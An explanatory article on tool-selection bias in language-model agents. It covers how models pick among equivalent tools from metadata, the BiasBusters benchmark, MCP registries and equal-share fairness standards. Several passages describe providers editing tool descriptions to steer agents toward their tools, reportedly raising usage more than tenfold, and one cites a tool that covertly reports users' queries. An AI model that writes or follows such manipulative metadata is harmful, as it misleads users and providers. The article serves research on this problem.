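# Tool-selection bias in large language models

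## How a language model comes to choose a tool

Tool-selection bias is the tendency of large language models to favour some outside services over others that would do the same job, for reasons unrelated to how well those services fit the task. A large language model is a program that has learned from vast amounts of text to produce text; assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on one. By itself, the model can only write, so it cannot check a timetable or send a message, and its knowledge is limited to its training data. Developers get round these limits by connecting it to tools, which are outside services or functions that it can call, such as a weather service or a booking system. Each call passes through an application programming interface (API), and the company or developer that offers the tool is its provider. A model that carries out tasks by calling tools works as an agent.

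Often several tools fit a request. The model's choice then determines which service the user depends on and which provider gets the traffic, as well as the revenue if that provider charges per call.

*BiasBusters* (Blankenstein, Yu and colleagues, 2025), the main study of tool-selection bias, uses the request "What is the weather in Paris?" as an illustration. It tested models on ten groups of five tools, including a group for weather forecasting. Suppose that five weather services, A to E, belong to different companies and that each can correctly return the current conditions in Paris. These services are functionally equivalent, meaning that they can all carry out the request to the same standard. The assistant needs only one of them to answer the user.

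### From the request to the answer

Blankenstein and colleagues divide the work into four stages: planning, tool selection, tool calling and the writing of the answer.

In planning, the model works out what the user wants and, if necessary, splits the request into smaller jobs. The Paris request is a single job, but "Will I need an umbrella at tomorrow's meeting?" is two, because the model must find the meeting's location in a calendar before it can check the weather there.

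Selection usually has two steps. First, a search component called the retriever picks a handful of tools from the catalogue that seem to match the job. The application then copies a short written profile of each into the prompt, the text that the model reads before it responds, and the model picks one without first testing the five services to see which works best. The model writes the tool's name in the same way as any other text. It assigns a probability to each possible next fragment, and the software draws one according to those probabilities. The same request sent 100 times might therefore go to service A 70 times and to service C 30 times. Blankenstein and colleagues had their models write a few words of reasoning before each choice, and a first look suggested that this reasoning often gave no explicit grounds for choosing the particular tool.

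To call the tool, the model writes the inputs the service needs, here "Paris" in the right field. The application turns this into a working call, sends it and adds the result to the prompt. The model may then call another tool or write the answer, such as "fourteen degrees and cloudy". The answer would read the same whichever of the five services had supplied the figures.

### What the model sees of a tool

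Faghih, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gaming Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs*, looked at the main ways of connecting tools to models, among them OpenAI's function calling and the developer kits LangChain and LlamaIndex. All of them show the model the same things: the tool's name, a description of what it does, and its parameter schema, which is the list of inputs that it accepts, with their names and structure. Together these make up the tool's metadata. The provider writes it. For the five weather services it might look like this (the entries are made up, in wording typical of real ones):

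| Service | Name | Description | Inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | get_weather | Get current weather for a location. | location |
| B | weather_current | Get current weather for a location. | input |
| C | get_weather | Get the weather at a specific location. | location, unit |
| D | current_weather | Returns temperature, humidity and conditions for a place. | city, country |
| E | get_weather | Get current weather for a location. Input: city name. Returns: current conditions. | input |

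The model is given no other information about the services. It has no access to their code or to records of how fast they respond, how often they fail or how good their forecasts have been. A provider can mention such things in the description, but the model has no other evidence for them, and Faghih and colleagues point out that the protocols don't restrict what a description may contain. The model has to choose between A and D from a line or two about each, whereas a programmer could run both for a week before choosing.

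OpenAI's *User Interaction*, a guide for developers written before ChatGPT had its present directory, describes a partial exception. It lists what ChatGPT weighs when considering an outside app, which includes the metadata, the conversation so far, with the results of earlier tool calls, and whether the user has already linked the app to an account. So if service B returned an error five minutes ago in the same chat, the model can take that into account. This is much less than a record of how the service has performed, but it can give the model more information in the middle of a conversation than at the start.

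### The Model Context Protocol and its registries

Agents often have several tools for one job, as in the weather example. Much of the reason is the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting applications to tools. Anthropic, the company behind Claude, released it in 2024.

Under MCP, the provider runs a server, a program that offers one or more tools. The application in which the user types, known as the host, connects to each server and fetches a list of its tools with their names, descriptions and parameter schemas. When the user makes a request, the host passes it to the model together with this metadata. Two servers may both offer a tool named get_weather, so the host must also mark which server each tool belongs to, and the model therefore sees the server's name too. The model returns a tool's name and inputs to the host, which sends the call to the right server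 and collects the result, so the model never communicates with a server directly.

A provider who has written one MCP server can offer it to every application that supports the standard, and no authority assigns names or rejects a new server because another already does the same job. Providers list their servers in registries, which are directories or marketplaces where agents and their developers can find them. In *Which Metadata Matters for LLM Tool Selection in MCP?*, Li, Qiao and Gao (2026) used the metadata of 367,174 tools from five registries (mcp.so, MCP Market, MCP Store, Pulse MCP and Smithery). That total includes duplicates, because the same tool can appear in several registries. To study particular tasks more closely, they removed the duplicates and any entries without a description or a parameter list. This left 639 tools for looking up the weather, 288 for sending an email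 and 247 for opening an issue on a software project.

Of the 288 email tools, 169 share the name send_email, but these have 78 different sets of parameters. The most common set (to, subject, body, cc, bcc) accounts for fewer than 15 per cent of the 169 tools, and 71 of the 78 sets are rare. The recipient field, for example, is "to" in one tool and "recipient_id" in another. A person skimming the names and descriptions would think most of these tools were the same. They differ in details meant for use when the tool is called, although Li and colleagues found that such details also affect which tool a model picks.

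Li and colleagues used an AI agent to group the tools by their descriptions, without running them. The 639 weather tools are therefore tools described as providing weather information, and some may be slow, abandoned or broken. This hardly matters for the model, which also has only the descriptions to go on, but it means the grouping doesn't show that the 639 tools are equivalent.

### The shortlist

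No application gives a model hundreds of thousands of tool descriptions at once, because a model can take in only a limited number of tokens (fragments of roughly a word or less) at a time. Anthropic's *Introducing advanced tool use on the Claude Developer Platform* gives the example of a setup with five servers and 58 tools, whose metadata takes up about 55,000 tokens before the user has typed a word. Long lists also lead to mistakes. In Anthropic's internal tests with large tool libraries, letting the model search for tools instead of loading them all at the start raised the accuracy of Claude Opus 4 from 49 to 74 per cent, and that of Opus 4.5 from 79.5 to 88.1 per cent.

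A retriever first narrows the set of tools that the model chooses from. One common design turns the request and each tool's metadata into lists of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers, and keeps the tools closest to the request. Other retrievers match words in the request to words in the metadata. Both kinds rely on text that the tools' providers wrote, and both can favour one service over another before the model makes its choice.

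A tool's chance of being called is the probability that it reaches the shortlist multiplied by the probability that the model then picks it. If service B makes the shortlist for half of all weather requests and the model picks it a fifth of the time when it is present, B gets a tenth of the calls. If B never makes the shortlist, it gets no calls, even if the model is unbiased.

The experiments on tool choice mostly leave out this first step. Blankenstein and colleagues gave the model all five members of a group each time, and Li and colleagues gave it a fixed set of two, three or five candidates. This is a sensible way to isolate the model's own preferences, but the resulting figures describe only the second of the two probabilities. The shares that providers see in practice could therefore be more or less lopsided than the experiments suggest.

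### How current products narrow the field

Anthropic and OpenAI both offer developers a built-in tool search, but the two search different information. According to Anthropic's current documentation, *Tool search tool*, its search covers tool names, descriptions, argument names (the names of the inputs) and argument descriptions. Developers can make up to 10,000 tools searchable. Each search returns at most five tools by default, though the model can request more results.

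The model can search with a text pattern or with a query in ordinary words. A broad pattern such as "weather" would find all five Paris services, while "get_weather" would find only A, C and E. If the model writes a query in ordinary words, the software ranks the services with BM25, a long-established formula that scores texts higher for containing the query's words, especially the rarer ones. For the query "current weather", service C would normally rank below A, because the word "current" doesn't appear in C's entry. A default search returns up to five services, so all five may still appear. If the catalogue had forty weather services, at least thirty-five would be left out, and small differences in wording could decide which.

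Anthropic also advises developers to keep their three to five most-used tools loaded at all times, which saves time because the model can call them without searching. This presumably also favors those tools, since a model with service A already loaded has little need to search for service B.

In OpenAI's *Tool search*, the model does more of the narrowing itself. It first sees the name and description of each searchable tool or, for tools grouped on an MCP server, only the server's name and description. It then decides what to load, and it cannot use any tool it leaves unloaded. Parameter schemas arrive only with the loaded tools, so they cannot affect this choice, whereas Anthropic's search uses the names of the inputs from the start. A weather service with a vague description but well-named inputs could therefore do better under Anthropic's search than under OpenAI's.

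Both companies tell providers that wording matters. Anthropic recommends descriptions with keywords that match how users describe their tasks. OpenAI's *Optimize Metadata* advises providers to treat metadata "like product copy" by collecting sample requests, checking which ones lead ChatGPT to call the tool, and revising one field at a time. However, OpenAI bars promotional names such as "pick_me" from its plugin directory, as well as descriptions that try to steer the model away from a rival's tools. A provider may therefore tune a description until the model calls the tool more often, as long as the text is accurate and doesn't discourage the use of competitors' tools, though it must sometimes be hard to tell acceptable tuning from the kind OpenAI bars.

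For ordinary users, who never see a tool search, the set of available tools starts to narrow in an app directory. ChatGPT's directory offers plugins, which can contain connections to outside services, instructions for particular tasks, or both. According to OpenAI's *Plugins in ChatGPT*, the assistant automatically uses installed plugins when they are relevant and can suggest others during a conversation. Someone who has installed only service D has in effect already chosen among the five, either in the directory or by accepting a suggestion.

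Claude's directory lists MCP servers, which it calls connectors. Anthropic ranks them by usage, as app stores do, and accepts no payment for placement or recommendation. Ranking by usage can keep popular connectors at the top, because people find those first. For some kinds of service, including music, restaurant booking and rides, Claude can show the connectors that fit and wait for the user to pick one, even if the user has already connected one of them. It can skip this step when the user has named a connector or has used it for that kind of request before. Claude can use other connectors without asking once the user has linked them.

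## When a preference counts as a bias

Blankenstein and colleagues define tool-selection bias as systematically favouring certain tools "for reasons unrelated to the APIs' true relevance or utility for the task". A model that sends 70 of 100 weather requests to service A is not biased by this definition if it does so because A is the only one of the five services that covers the towns the users asked about.

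### The parts of the definition

Because the tendency has to be systematic, a single choice can't show it. Choices are partly random, so even a model with no preference will sometimes pick the same service three times in a row. Blankenstein and colleagues ran each group of tools 500 times (100 requests, each with the tools in five different orders) and repeated the whole experiment three times. The average bias scores barely changed between repeats, so the preferences weren't just random variation. They also depended on the system prompt, the standing instructions that an application gives the model before a conversation starts. When the researchers reworded it for GPT-3.5, the tools the model favoured changed, drastically in some groups. A company that measures the bias in one application therefore can't assume that the same model will favour the same tools in another.

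A model favours a tool, in the sense used here, when it picks that tool more often than some standard allows. This doesn't imply liking or intention. Blankenstein and colleagues' standard is an equal share for every tool that can do the job. A model can also favour a position in the list rather than a particular service. Some models tend to pick whichever tool comes first. If the order changes from request to request so that each service is sometimes first, none gains overall, but within each request the model has still favoured one of them for no good reason. Blankenstein and colleagues measure this separately, as position bias.

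Nobody can directly observe a model's reasons for choosing a tool, so researchers infer them by changing one feature of the tool's metadata, keeping everything else the same, and checking whether the model's choices shift. If they do, the feature was among the reasons, but the experiment doesn't show whether it was a good one.

The philosopher Thomas Kelly treats bias as a systematic departure from a norm, often the norm of treating like cases alike, according to *Bias*, a review of his book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews. The reviewer adds that the cases must be alike in relevant ways, so a basketball team that hires better players over worse ones isn't biased. Judging whether a model's choice of tool is biased therefore requires deciding which differences between two services may properly affect the choice.

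The word "bias" doesn't always imply criticism. Danks and London (2017), in *Algorithmic Bias in Autonomous Systems*, use it neutrally, for any deviation from a standard, while Berker (2025), in *Comments on Kelly*, argues against giving the word a separate neutral sense. Blankenstein and colleagues in effect use both senses. They define bias critically, as a preference without a proper reason, but their scores measure any departure from equal shares. A high score therefore shows bias in the critical sense only if the tools were equal in the ways that matter. Waters and Honenberger (2025), in *AI biases as asymmetries*, recommend that anyone who calls a system biased specify which standard it violates and why the violation is undesirable. That would help here, because readers can easily mistake a high score for a criticism.

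### Relevance, usefulness and evidence

A tool can be relevant to a request without being any good, and its description can make it look better or worse than it is. It helps to keep four things apart:

| | Example for a weather service | Can the model see it? |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance to the request | It covers Paris and returns current conditions | Only through the metadata |
| Usefulness in fact | Its readings are accurate, it responds quickly, it costs little and it rarely fails | Not directly |
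| Evidence of usefulness | A line in the description about how often the readings are updated | Yes |
| Features that are evidence of nothing | First place in the list; "Get the weather" instead of "Get weather" | Yes |

The relevance and usefulness in the definition are properties of the service. The model has to infer them from the metadata and what it learned in training, and either can be misleading.

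Anand and Chattaraj (2026), in *Diagnosing Tool-Selection Reasoning in LLM Agents with Canary Tools*, describe a recurring failure to judge relevance, in which an agent faced with two similar tools picks the one with the right sort of name but the wrong function. They plant decoy tools among the real ones, each built to expose a particular weakness in the agent's reasoning. Choosing a decoy is an error because another tool was the right answer, whereas tool-selection bias concerns choices in which none of the candidates is wrong.

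Descriptions can also be false. *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared 19,200 tool descriptions with the code behind them and found a mismatch in 9.93 per cent. Many of these descriptions claimed functions that the code didn't provide, which can draw a model away from tools with more accurate descriptions. Other tools did more than their descriptions disclosed. In one of the paper's illustrations, a weather tool also stores the city the user asked about and reports the query to an analytics service. A language model made the comparisons, so some individual judgments may be wrong.

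Still, about nine in ten descriptions matched their code, so a model that relies on descriptions will usually be right about what a tool does. The comparison didn't cover how well the tools work, and a weather service that matches its description can still give poor forecasts.

### What makes tools functionally equivalent

Whether two tools are functionally equivalent depends on the request. Two email tools may be interchangeable for a simple message, but if only one has a field for copying in a second person, they are not equivalent when the user asks for a copy. Li and colleagues tested this case. When the user didn't ask for a copy, the five models picked the tool with the extra field in 45 to 63 per cent of trials. When the user did, they picked that tool in every valid trial, even when it was second in the list. This preference isn't a bias, because only that tool had the field needed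 for the copy.

A benchmark for bias therefore needs groups of similar tools, and requests that every tool in a group can handle. Blankenstein and colleagues started from a catalogue that an earlier project, ToolLLM, had collected from RapidAPI, an online marketplace for APIs. They chose a few "seed" tools for general tasks, such as translation or weather forecasting. For each seed, they searched the catalogue for the tools whose metadata was closest in meaning to the seed's, much as a retriever does.

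Two tools can be close in meaning without doing the same job, so the researchers had GPT-4 check each group for tools that couldn't perform the same task as the rest. They removed these outliers and repeated the check until GPT-4 found no more or the process reached a set number of rounds. They then discarded groups with three members or fewer and inspected and refined the rest by hand, which left ten groups of five.

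GPT-4 also wrote the requests and was told that every tool in the group must be able to satisfy them. Some requests still favoured one provider, for instance by mentioning a feature of its product. In those cases, the researchers wrote neutral templates, such as a request for the latest headlines from a given country on a given topic, and GPT-4 filled in the blanks. The researchers then reviewed all 1,000 requests by hand, 100 per group, and removed any that favoured a single provider or relied on specialised inputs.

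All of these checks rely on text. They give good grounds for thinking that the five tools in a group offer the same thing, but none involves calling the services and comparing the results. Some of the 50 may not have worked. In *StableToolBench*, Guo, Cheng and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 Turbo write calls to the APIs in the ToolLLM catalogue, and only 44.4 per cent of the calls succeeded. Most of the others failed because the API was unavailable, and some because the caller lacked authorisation. *SEAL* (2024), a separate evaluation of how models use APIs, describes ToolBench, the benchmark built on this catalogue, as "highly unstable".

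The 44.4 per cent figure covers the whole catalogue, and the tools that Blankenstein and colleagues chose may have been better than average. Some of the failures also came from errors in the benchmark's local copy of the documentation. But if the 50 tools had worked at that rate, only about 22 would have returned an answer. When Blankenstein and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 mini only one weather tool at a time, picked at random from five, the model still underused one of them. They suspect that it had trouble calling that tool correctly.

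These doubts weaken the diagnosis of bias less than they might seem to. A model that has never called a service can't prefer it for being fast or avoid it for being down, unless the service's metadata or the model's training data contain some information about its speed or availability. The benchmark is therefore fairly good evidence that models choose tools for other reasons, but weaker evidence that they should have chosen all five equally often.

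The word "equivalent" is also ambiguous. In the strict sense, equivalent tools carry out a request to the same standard. Blankenstein and colleagues use a looser sense when they discuss users, warning that a model may favour a tool that is slower, less accurate or more expensive than its functionally equivalent alternatives. In this sense, tools are equivalent if they can all do the job, however well or badly. A model that preferred the fastest of these tools for its speed would get a high bias score, even though speed is a good reason to choose a tool. Expecting a model to choose each tool equally often only makes sense if the tools are equivalent in the strict sense, or if the model has no information about how they differ.

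Li and colleagues avoid the problem by making up the tools they compare. Within each comparison, the tools have the same metadata except for one field and a random two-letter suffix that tells them apart, and none of the tools is run. The tools are therefore equivalent by design, so any consistent preference must come from their presentation or order. However, such experiments can't show whether the tools that models prefer in real registries are better or worse than the alternatives.

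### Five hard cases

A preference for the first tool in a list is easy to classify as a bias, because a tool's position has no bearing on its quality. Many other features might have some bearing on quality.

A clearer description can make one service more useful than another even if both companies resell identical data. In the weather example, services B and E each have a single field called "input". E's description says that this should be a city name, whereas B's field might require a city, a postcode or a pair of coordinates. A model that prefers E for this reason lowers the risk of a failed call. E's advantage over service A is smaller because A's field is called "location".

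Li and colleagues found that models tend to prefer tool descriptions that explain the inputs. In their email task, GPT-5.4 mini, Gemini 3.5 Flash and DeepSeek V4 Pro preferred the fuller description when a minority of the candidates had one. When most of the candidates had one, the preference disappeared, and Gemini leaned towards the brief description instead. An explanation is just as helpful when other tools have one too, so the models seem to prefer it partly because it stands out.

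A preference for a well-known brand is harder to judge. Suppose service C belongs to a famous weather company and D to an unknown firm. The name is evidence of quality if the company became famous for good forecasts and the model's training data reflected that, for example in reviews or comparisons. If the name simply appeared often, it is little evidence of quality. The model would prefer C in either case. Moving the famous name to another service would show whether the model relies on the name, but a sensible person might rely on it too. Only data on how C and D perform could show whether the preference is justified.

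In the BiasBusters benchmark, tool names don't seem to explain much of the models' preferences. Blankenstein and colleagues replaced the names with random strings and, in another test, swapped them within each group of tools. Both changes shifted the models' choices less, and less predictably, than scrambling the descriptions did. The result might be different for services with famous names.

In the third case, A's description includes a true claim that its developers actively maintain it. C's developers maintain their service just as well but don't mention it. A and C are equally good, so their actual usefulness gives no reason to prefer A. The evidence may give one, depending on which other tools' descriptions include the same claim.

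Suppose, for example, that developers maintain 600 of 1,000 weather tools and have abandoned the other 400, and that 30 per cent of the maintained tools carry the claim but only 3 per cent of the abandoned ones do. The claim then appears on 180 maintained tools and 12 abandoned ones, so a tool with the claim has a 94 per cent chance of being maintained, compared with 52 per cent for a tool without it. If nothing else distinguishes the tools, it makes sense to pick one with the claim every time.

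Suppose that providers of abandoned tools then discover that the claim attracts calls, and 30 per cent of them add it as well. The chance is now 60 per cent with or without the claim, so the claim is worthless as evidence. A model that still prefers tools with the claim is now biased, even though its behaviour hasn't changed. This could easily happen in practice. Faghih and colleagues found that edits to a description can increase a tool's usage more than tenfold, so providers have a strong incentive to copy whatever works.

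The fourth case is a parameter name that suggests a different input. Li and colleagues offered models two email tools that differed only in the name of the recipient field, which was "to" in one and "recipient_id" in the other. The models almost always avoided the second. Both fields take an email address, so the tools are equally useful, but "recipient_id" seems to require an internal identifier that the user hasn't supplied, which makes the tool look unusable. The preference largely disappeared when Li and colleagues gave both fields the same description, so the models seem to have drawn a reasonable conclusion from a misleading name.

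On a literal reading of the definition this is a bias, because the preference has nothing to do with how useful the tools actually are. The reviewer in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews would probably disagree. The reviewer argues against Kelly that people who follow misleading evidence aren't biased, even if they end up with false beliefs. People who once believed that the sun goes round the earth were fitting their beliefs to the evidence they had. By the same reasoning, a model that avoids "recipient_id" is mistaken but not biased, and the provider can correct the mistake by adding a short description.

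Finally, a tool may be slower in ways the model can't see. Suppose D takes eight seconds to respond and the other services take one, but the metadata doesn't show this. If the model picks D 70% of the time because of a quirk in D's wording, it is biased and most of its users have to wait. An unbiased model that divided its calls equally would still send a fifth of its users to D. If D were the fastest service instead, the first model would be just as biased, but its users would benefit by luck. Whether a preference is a bias is therefore a separate question from whether it harms anyone.

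Waters and Honenberger also argue that a bias can be objectionable because it leads to inaccurate results, treats some people unfairly, or departs from a sound way of reaching decisions. When only the process is faulty, they think that whether it is acceptable usually depends on how accurate and reliable the results still are. A model that chooses a weather service because of a quirk of wording is using a poor process whichever service it picks, but users have little to complain about if the service is good.

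The parameter name and the maintenance claim show that the definition can be read in two ways. "Unrelated to true utility" can mean unrelated to how good the tool is, or unrelated to any evidence of how good it is. The first reading is better for studying how a model's choices affect users and providers, because those effects don't depend on what the model could have known. The second is better for understanding and correcting a model, because it separates models that respond to irrelevant features, which need to choose differently, from models that respond sensibly to bad information, which need better metadata.

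### Similarity between request and description

According to Blankenstein and colleagues, the strongest driver of selection is how similar the request and the tool's metadata are in meaning. For each of the 50 tools, they measured how closely the group's requests resembled the description of the tool as a whole and, separately, the description of the specific function. They then correlated each measure with the tools' selection shares, on a scale from −1 to 1 where 0 means no linear relationship.

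They report these correlations for three models, six in all. Only two were statistically significant at the usual threshold, both for the description of the specific function, at 0.33 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 0.41 for Qwen3. The two for GPT-4.1 mini were positive but weak enough to be due to chance, and one of Gemini's was slightly negative. A correlation of 0.41 accounts for only about 17 per cent of the variation in selection shares. The researchers also combined the two similarity measures with five other features, including the length of the description, the number of inputs and the use of promotional words. All seven together explained between 14 and 39 per cent of the variation, depending on the model.

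Similarity was therefore the best predictor among the features they tested, but this doesn't establish that it was the "strongest driver" of the choice. The tests with scrambled descriptions are better evidence that descriptions affect the choice. However, scrambling a description destroys everything it conveys, so these tests can't isolate the effect of its similarity to the request.

Similarity between a request and a tool's description is a reasonable way to find a suitable tool. Given a weather service, a currency converter and a translator, a model that picks the description closest to "What is the weather in Paris?" will pick the right one, and retrievers rely on the same principle. Similarity is of little use for choosing among five weather services that can all answer the question. "Get current weather for a location" is closer to the user's wording than "Returns temperature, humidity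 and conditions for a place", but both services would report the weather in Paris.

One could reply that the model doesn't know that the tools are equivalent, so a close match may be the safest choice. If the model has even a slight doubt about whether D covers what the user wants, and no other reason to choose D, it makes sense to pick A every time. The strength of this defence depends on how much doubt the model has. In a separate test, Blankenstein and colleagues gave Qwen3-14B, a fairly small model, lists of eight tools and asked which could handle a given request. It identified 89 per cent of the suitable tools and almost never included an unsuitable one.

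So even a small model can usually tell that a tool is suitable, however it is worded. Doubt may explain why models avoid some of the remaining 11 per cent. When the model has no such doubt, a preference for the closest wording looks like a bias. If the tools are equally good, the user loses nothing, but a provider who wrote "conditions" instead of "weather" gets fewer calls. Asking the same model first to list the suitable tools and then to choose one would show how much of its preference comes from doubt.

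## Equal shares as the standard of comparison

Blankenstein and colleagues judge bias against equal shares: if K tools can all solve a query, a perfectly unbiased model would pick each with probability 1/K, or 20 per cent for each of the five weather services. They don't spell out an argument for this standard, but it seems to run as follows:

1. The K tools serve the request equally well.
2. Usefulness therefore gives no reason to favour any of them.
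3. A chooser that goes only by usefulness is therefore indifferent between them.
4. An indifferent chooser picks each tool with probability 1/K.

An assistant with no reason to prefer any of five equally useful services doesn't have to call them equally often, because indifference doesn't determine how to break a tie. If it always calls service A, it makes no mistake about usefulness, since none of the other four would have done better. Similarly, a shopper who sees no difference between ten cartons of the same milk can take the nearest one every time.

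### What indifference allows

The philosophers Edna Ullmann-Margalit and Sidney Morgenbesser distinguished choosing from picking in a 1977 paper. As the legal scholar Cass Sunstein recounts in *Picking vs. Choosing*, people choose when they prefer one option to the others, and can only pick when they have no such preference. Stone (2014), in *Non-Reasoned Decision-Making*, counts picking as one of four ways to decide when reasons don't settle the matter, along with randomizing, deferring and judging, and holds that each may be appropriate in different circumstances. An assistant with five equally good weather services could settle on any one of them, draw lots or leave the decision to the user. Of these, only drawing lots gives each service an equal probability of 1/K.

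*Randomization vs. Selection*, a paper on how to choose without a preference, concludes that randomizing between options of equal value is no worse than deliberately selecting one. So a fixed default and an even split are equally useful.

Equal shares also don't prove indifference. *Indifference, indecisiveness, experimentation, and stochastic choice* (Ok and Tserenjigmid, 2022) lists three reasons why someone's choices may look random. The person may be indifferent, unable to decide, or willing to occasionally try an option other than the best one. A model that calls each weather service a fifth of the time meets the standard whichever explanation is true.

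### The missing premise

One way to complete the argument is to require that the chooser's probabilities depend only on usefulness. This is stricter than having no other reason for a preference, because it also covers how the chooser breaks ties. Equal shares then follow by symmetry. If two equally useful services, A and B, exchange everything that has no bearing on usefulness, such as their names, wording and places in the list, A keeps its old probability because nothing that may affect the choice has changed. But A now looks exactly as B did, so it must also have B's old probability, and the two probabilities are equal. The same is true of every other pair, and K equal probabilities that add up to 1 must each be 1/K.

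A fixed default fails this requirement because a model that always calls A must recognise it by some feature, such as its name, that has nothing to do with how good the service is. On a literal reading of Blankenstein and colleagues' definition, even a harmless alphabetical default is a bias. That seems too strict, because a developer may settle on A so that an application behaves the same way every day, which is useful even if B would have done just as well.

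Another possible premise is that providers of equally good tools should have an equal chance of having their tools called. Blankenstein and colleagues come close to this when they write that usage, and thus revenue, should ideally split equally between tools with identical functions. This is a moral premise about what providers are due, and it needs its own defence.

The equal-share standard has a close precedent in research on search engines. In *Evaluating Stochastic Rankings with Expected Exposure*, Diaz, Mitra and colleagues (2020) propose that items equally relevant to a given information need should get the same expected exposure. Exposure is the attention an item gets from users, which depends on its place in the results. A fixed ranking of equally relevant items always violates this principle, because one of them has to come first. A search engine can satisfy it on average by shuffling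 those items each time.

The equal-shares standard is a special case of this principle. In one of the models that Diaz and colleagues use, the item at rank i gets attention γ^i, where ranks start at 0 and γ, a number between 0 and 1, stands for the user's patience. If m items are equally relevant, each should expect

(1 − γ^m) / (m(1 − γ)).

When an agent calls only one tool, the tool in first place gets everything. In this case γ = 0, and the formula reduces to 1/m.

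### Objections to equal shares

Developers have good reasons to want a stable default. If an application calls A on Monday and D on Tuesday, a bug that appears only with D's output is hard to reproduce. A user who follows the temperature over a week may also see jumps caused by switching services. But a developer can keep a stable default and still meet the equal-shares standard across many applications by choosing a service at random once for each application and keeping it.

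Models also often lack the stable favourite that the objection depends on. In the BiasBusters experiments, rewording the system prompt changed GPT-3.5's favourites. In *Advertising to Agents*, Wang (2026) gave two small OpenAI models pairs of tools with identical listings, and they chose the first-listed tool about 72 percentage points more often than the second. With such a model, the default is whichever tool the host lists first, so it can change whenever the host reorders the list. A developer who wants predictability would do better to specify the tool in the application's code.

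A more serious objection is that real tools are rarely equal. In *Do LLMs Favor Their Providers?*, Catal, Wolf and colleagues (2026) compared how often models write code for different companies' cloud services. They chose services with documented alternatives, but warn that the alternatives can differ in popularity, maturity and exact behaviour. Suppose four of the weather services answer 95 per cent of calls and D answers 75 per cent. With equal shares, users would get an answer 91 per cent of the time, compared with 95 per cent if the model avoided D.

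In such a case, the standard applies only to the four better services. Under a rule from Diaz and colleagues, an ideal search engine sorts items by grade of relevance, and only items of the same grade should have equal expected exposure. If an agent calls a single tool, the tools in the best grade share all the calls equally, so A, B, C and E would get 25 per cent each and D none.

This works well when the grades are clear. But if A answers 95.1 per cent of calls and the others 95.0 per cent, a strict ranking would give A every call for an advantage that no user would notice. Diaz and colleagues raise the same concern about search, where a small difference in relevance can greatly change what producers earn. Someone therefore has to decide which differences are small enough to ignore.

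Tools can also be hard to compare, as when C is cheaper, D is faster, and there is no standard for how much speed is worth. *Randomization vs. Selection* shows that systematically randomizing between such options can lose money, unlike randomizing between options of equal value. For example, an agent subscribed to C might randomly switch to D, then randomly switch back after C's price has risen by a dollar. It would then be paying a dollar more for the service it started with. This risk arises when one choice affects the next, so it hardly matters for a single weather lookup but could matter for an agent that signs contracts.

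Reputation may also justify unequal shares, as when a company is famous for good forecasts. Blankenstein and colleagues measured the number of days since each tool first appeared, which is relevant because an older tool has had more time to earn a reputation. Age had a slightly negative correlation with selection share in all three models they report, between −0.14 and −0.20, but none of the correlations was statistically significant. Age is also a crude proxy for reputation. Still, there is no sign in these results that the models favored established services.

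Even when reputation is informative, a better new service has no chance to build a reputation if agents call only services they already know. Diaz and colleagues list preventing such runaway feedback loops as one advantage of requiring equal exposure for items of comparable relevance.

Finally, a random pick seems to be of little use to someone who wants the best forecast. If all five services are equally good, any of them will do. If one is better and the model has evidence of this, it should use that evidence. If one is better but the model can't tell which, a random draw finds it one time in five. An arbitrary default has the same chance of being the best, but it puts every user on the same service. Only data on how the services perform would improve the chance of picking the best one.

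These objections are stronger against using equal shares as a rule for running an application than against using them as a baseline in an experiment, where a departure from equal shares only needs to be explained.

### Equality within a query and across queries

Blankenstein and colleagues define the standard for a single query, but they calculate selection shares for a whole group of tools, pooling 100 queries and five list orders. The pooled shares can be equal even if the model always picks the same tool for a given query. Suppose users ask equally often about temperature, rain, wind, humidity and sunshine, and five services can each answer all of these questions. If a model always sends temperature questions to A, rain to B, wind to C, humidity to D and sunshine to E, each service gets exactly 20 per cent of the total.

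The following table compares this rule with three others, assuming the list order rotates so that each service comes first equally often.

| Rule | Equal totals over all queries? | Equal shares within one query, over all list orders? | Equal shares within one query, in one list order? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always call A | No | No | No |
| A different fixed service for each query | Yes | No | No |
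| Always call the first service in the list | Yes | Yes | No |
| Draw a service at random each time | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Shares among the tools can't expose a model that always calls the first service, which is why Blankenstein and colleagues score position bias separately.

Pooling queries can't create inequality between tools. If a model gave each tool a fifth of the calls within every query, the totals would also be equal, apart from chance. The unequal totals that Blankenstein and colleagues found are therefore sound evidence that shares were unequal within at least some queries. Pooling can hide inequality, though, because opposite preferences on different queries cancel out, so the true inequality within queries may well be greater than their scores show.

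The researchers had a practical reason to pool results across queries, since each query got only five trials per run. Even if tools were chosen completely at random, five calls would be split evenly among five tools less than 4 per cent of the time. Measuring shares within a query reliably would have required repeating it many more times.

In search, researchers have another reason to pool queries. *What's in a Query* (Balagopalan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) explains that users' attention often falls off down a list of results faster than relevance does. A single ranking then can't give people or items attention in proportion to their relevance, so researchers often add up attention and relevance over many queries. An agent that can repeat a query doesn't face this limit, because it can call a different tool each time.

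Diaz and colleagues prefer to measure exposure separately for each information need, because a system judged only on its totals might give an item more exposure for needs that it doesn't suit. An agent could similarly bring tool D's share up to 20 per cent by choosing it for the questions it answers worst. *Overview of the TREC 2019 Fair Ranking Track* (2020) describes a search competition whose organisers measured equality of exposure both per query and over all queries together. They gave participants several copies of each query and allowed a different ranking for each copy.

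Equal totals can be misleading even when they are accurate. Balagopalan and colleagues describe two equally relevant people who get the same total attention from searchers, one mostly for a flattering query and the other mostly for a damaging one. They use the term "fairwashing" for making a ranking appear fairer than it is by using a measure that ignores this difference. Similarly, if translation services charge by the word, a provider that receives only short texts could get a fifth of the calls but far less than a fifth of the revenue.

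Which kind of equality matters depends on the purpose. Total shares determine how much business a provider gets, but they also depend on what users ask. In the example with five questions, more questions about rain would raise B's share even if the model stayed the same. The totals are irrelevant to users who ask only about rain, because B always answers their questions.

### Other standards

The standard could instead be shares in proportion to quality, which is the usual idea of fair exposure in search. *Fairness of Exposure in Light of Incomplete Exposure Estimation* (2022) gives each item exposure in proportion to its merit, defined as relevance. Under this standard, K equally good tools would still get a share of 1/K each. If the tools differ in quality, comparing a model's choices with the standard shows whether it favours a tool by more than its quality warrants, for instance by sending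 60 per cent of requests to a service that is only slightly better than the rest.

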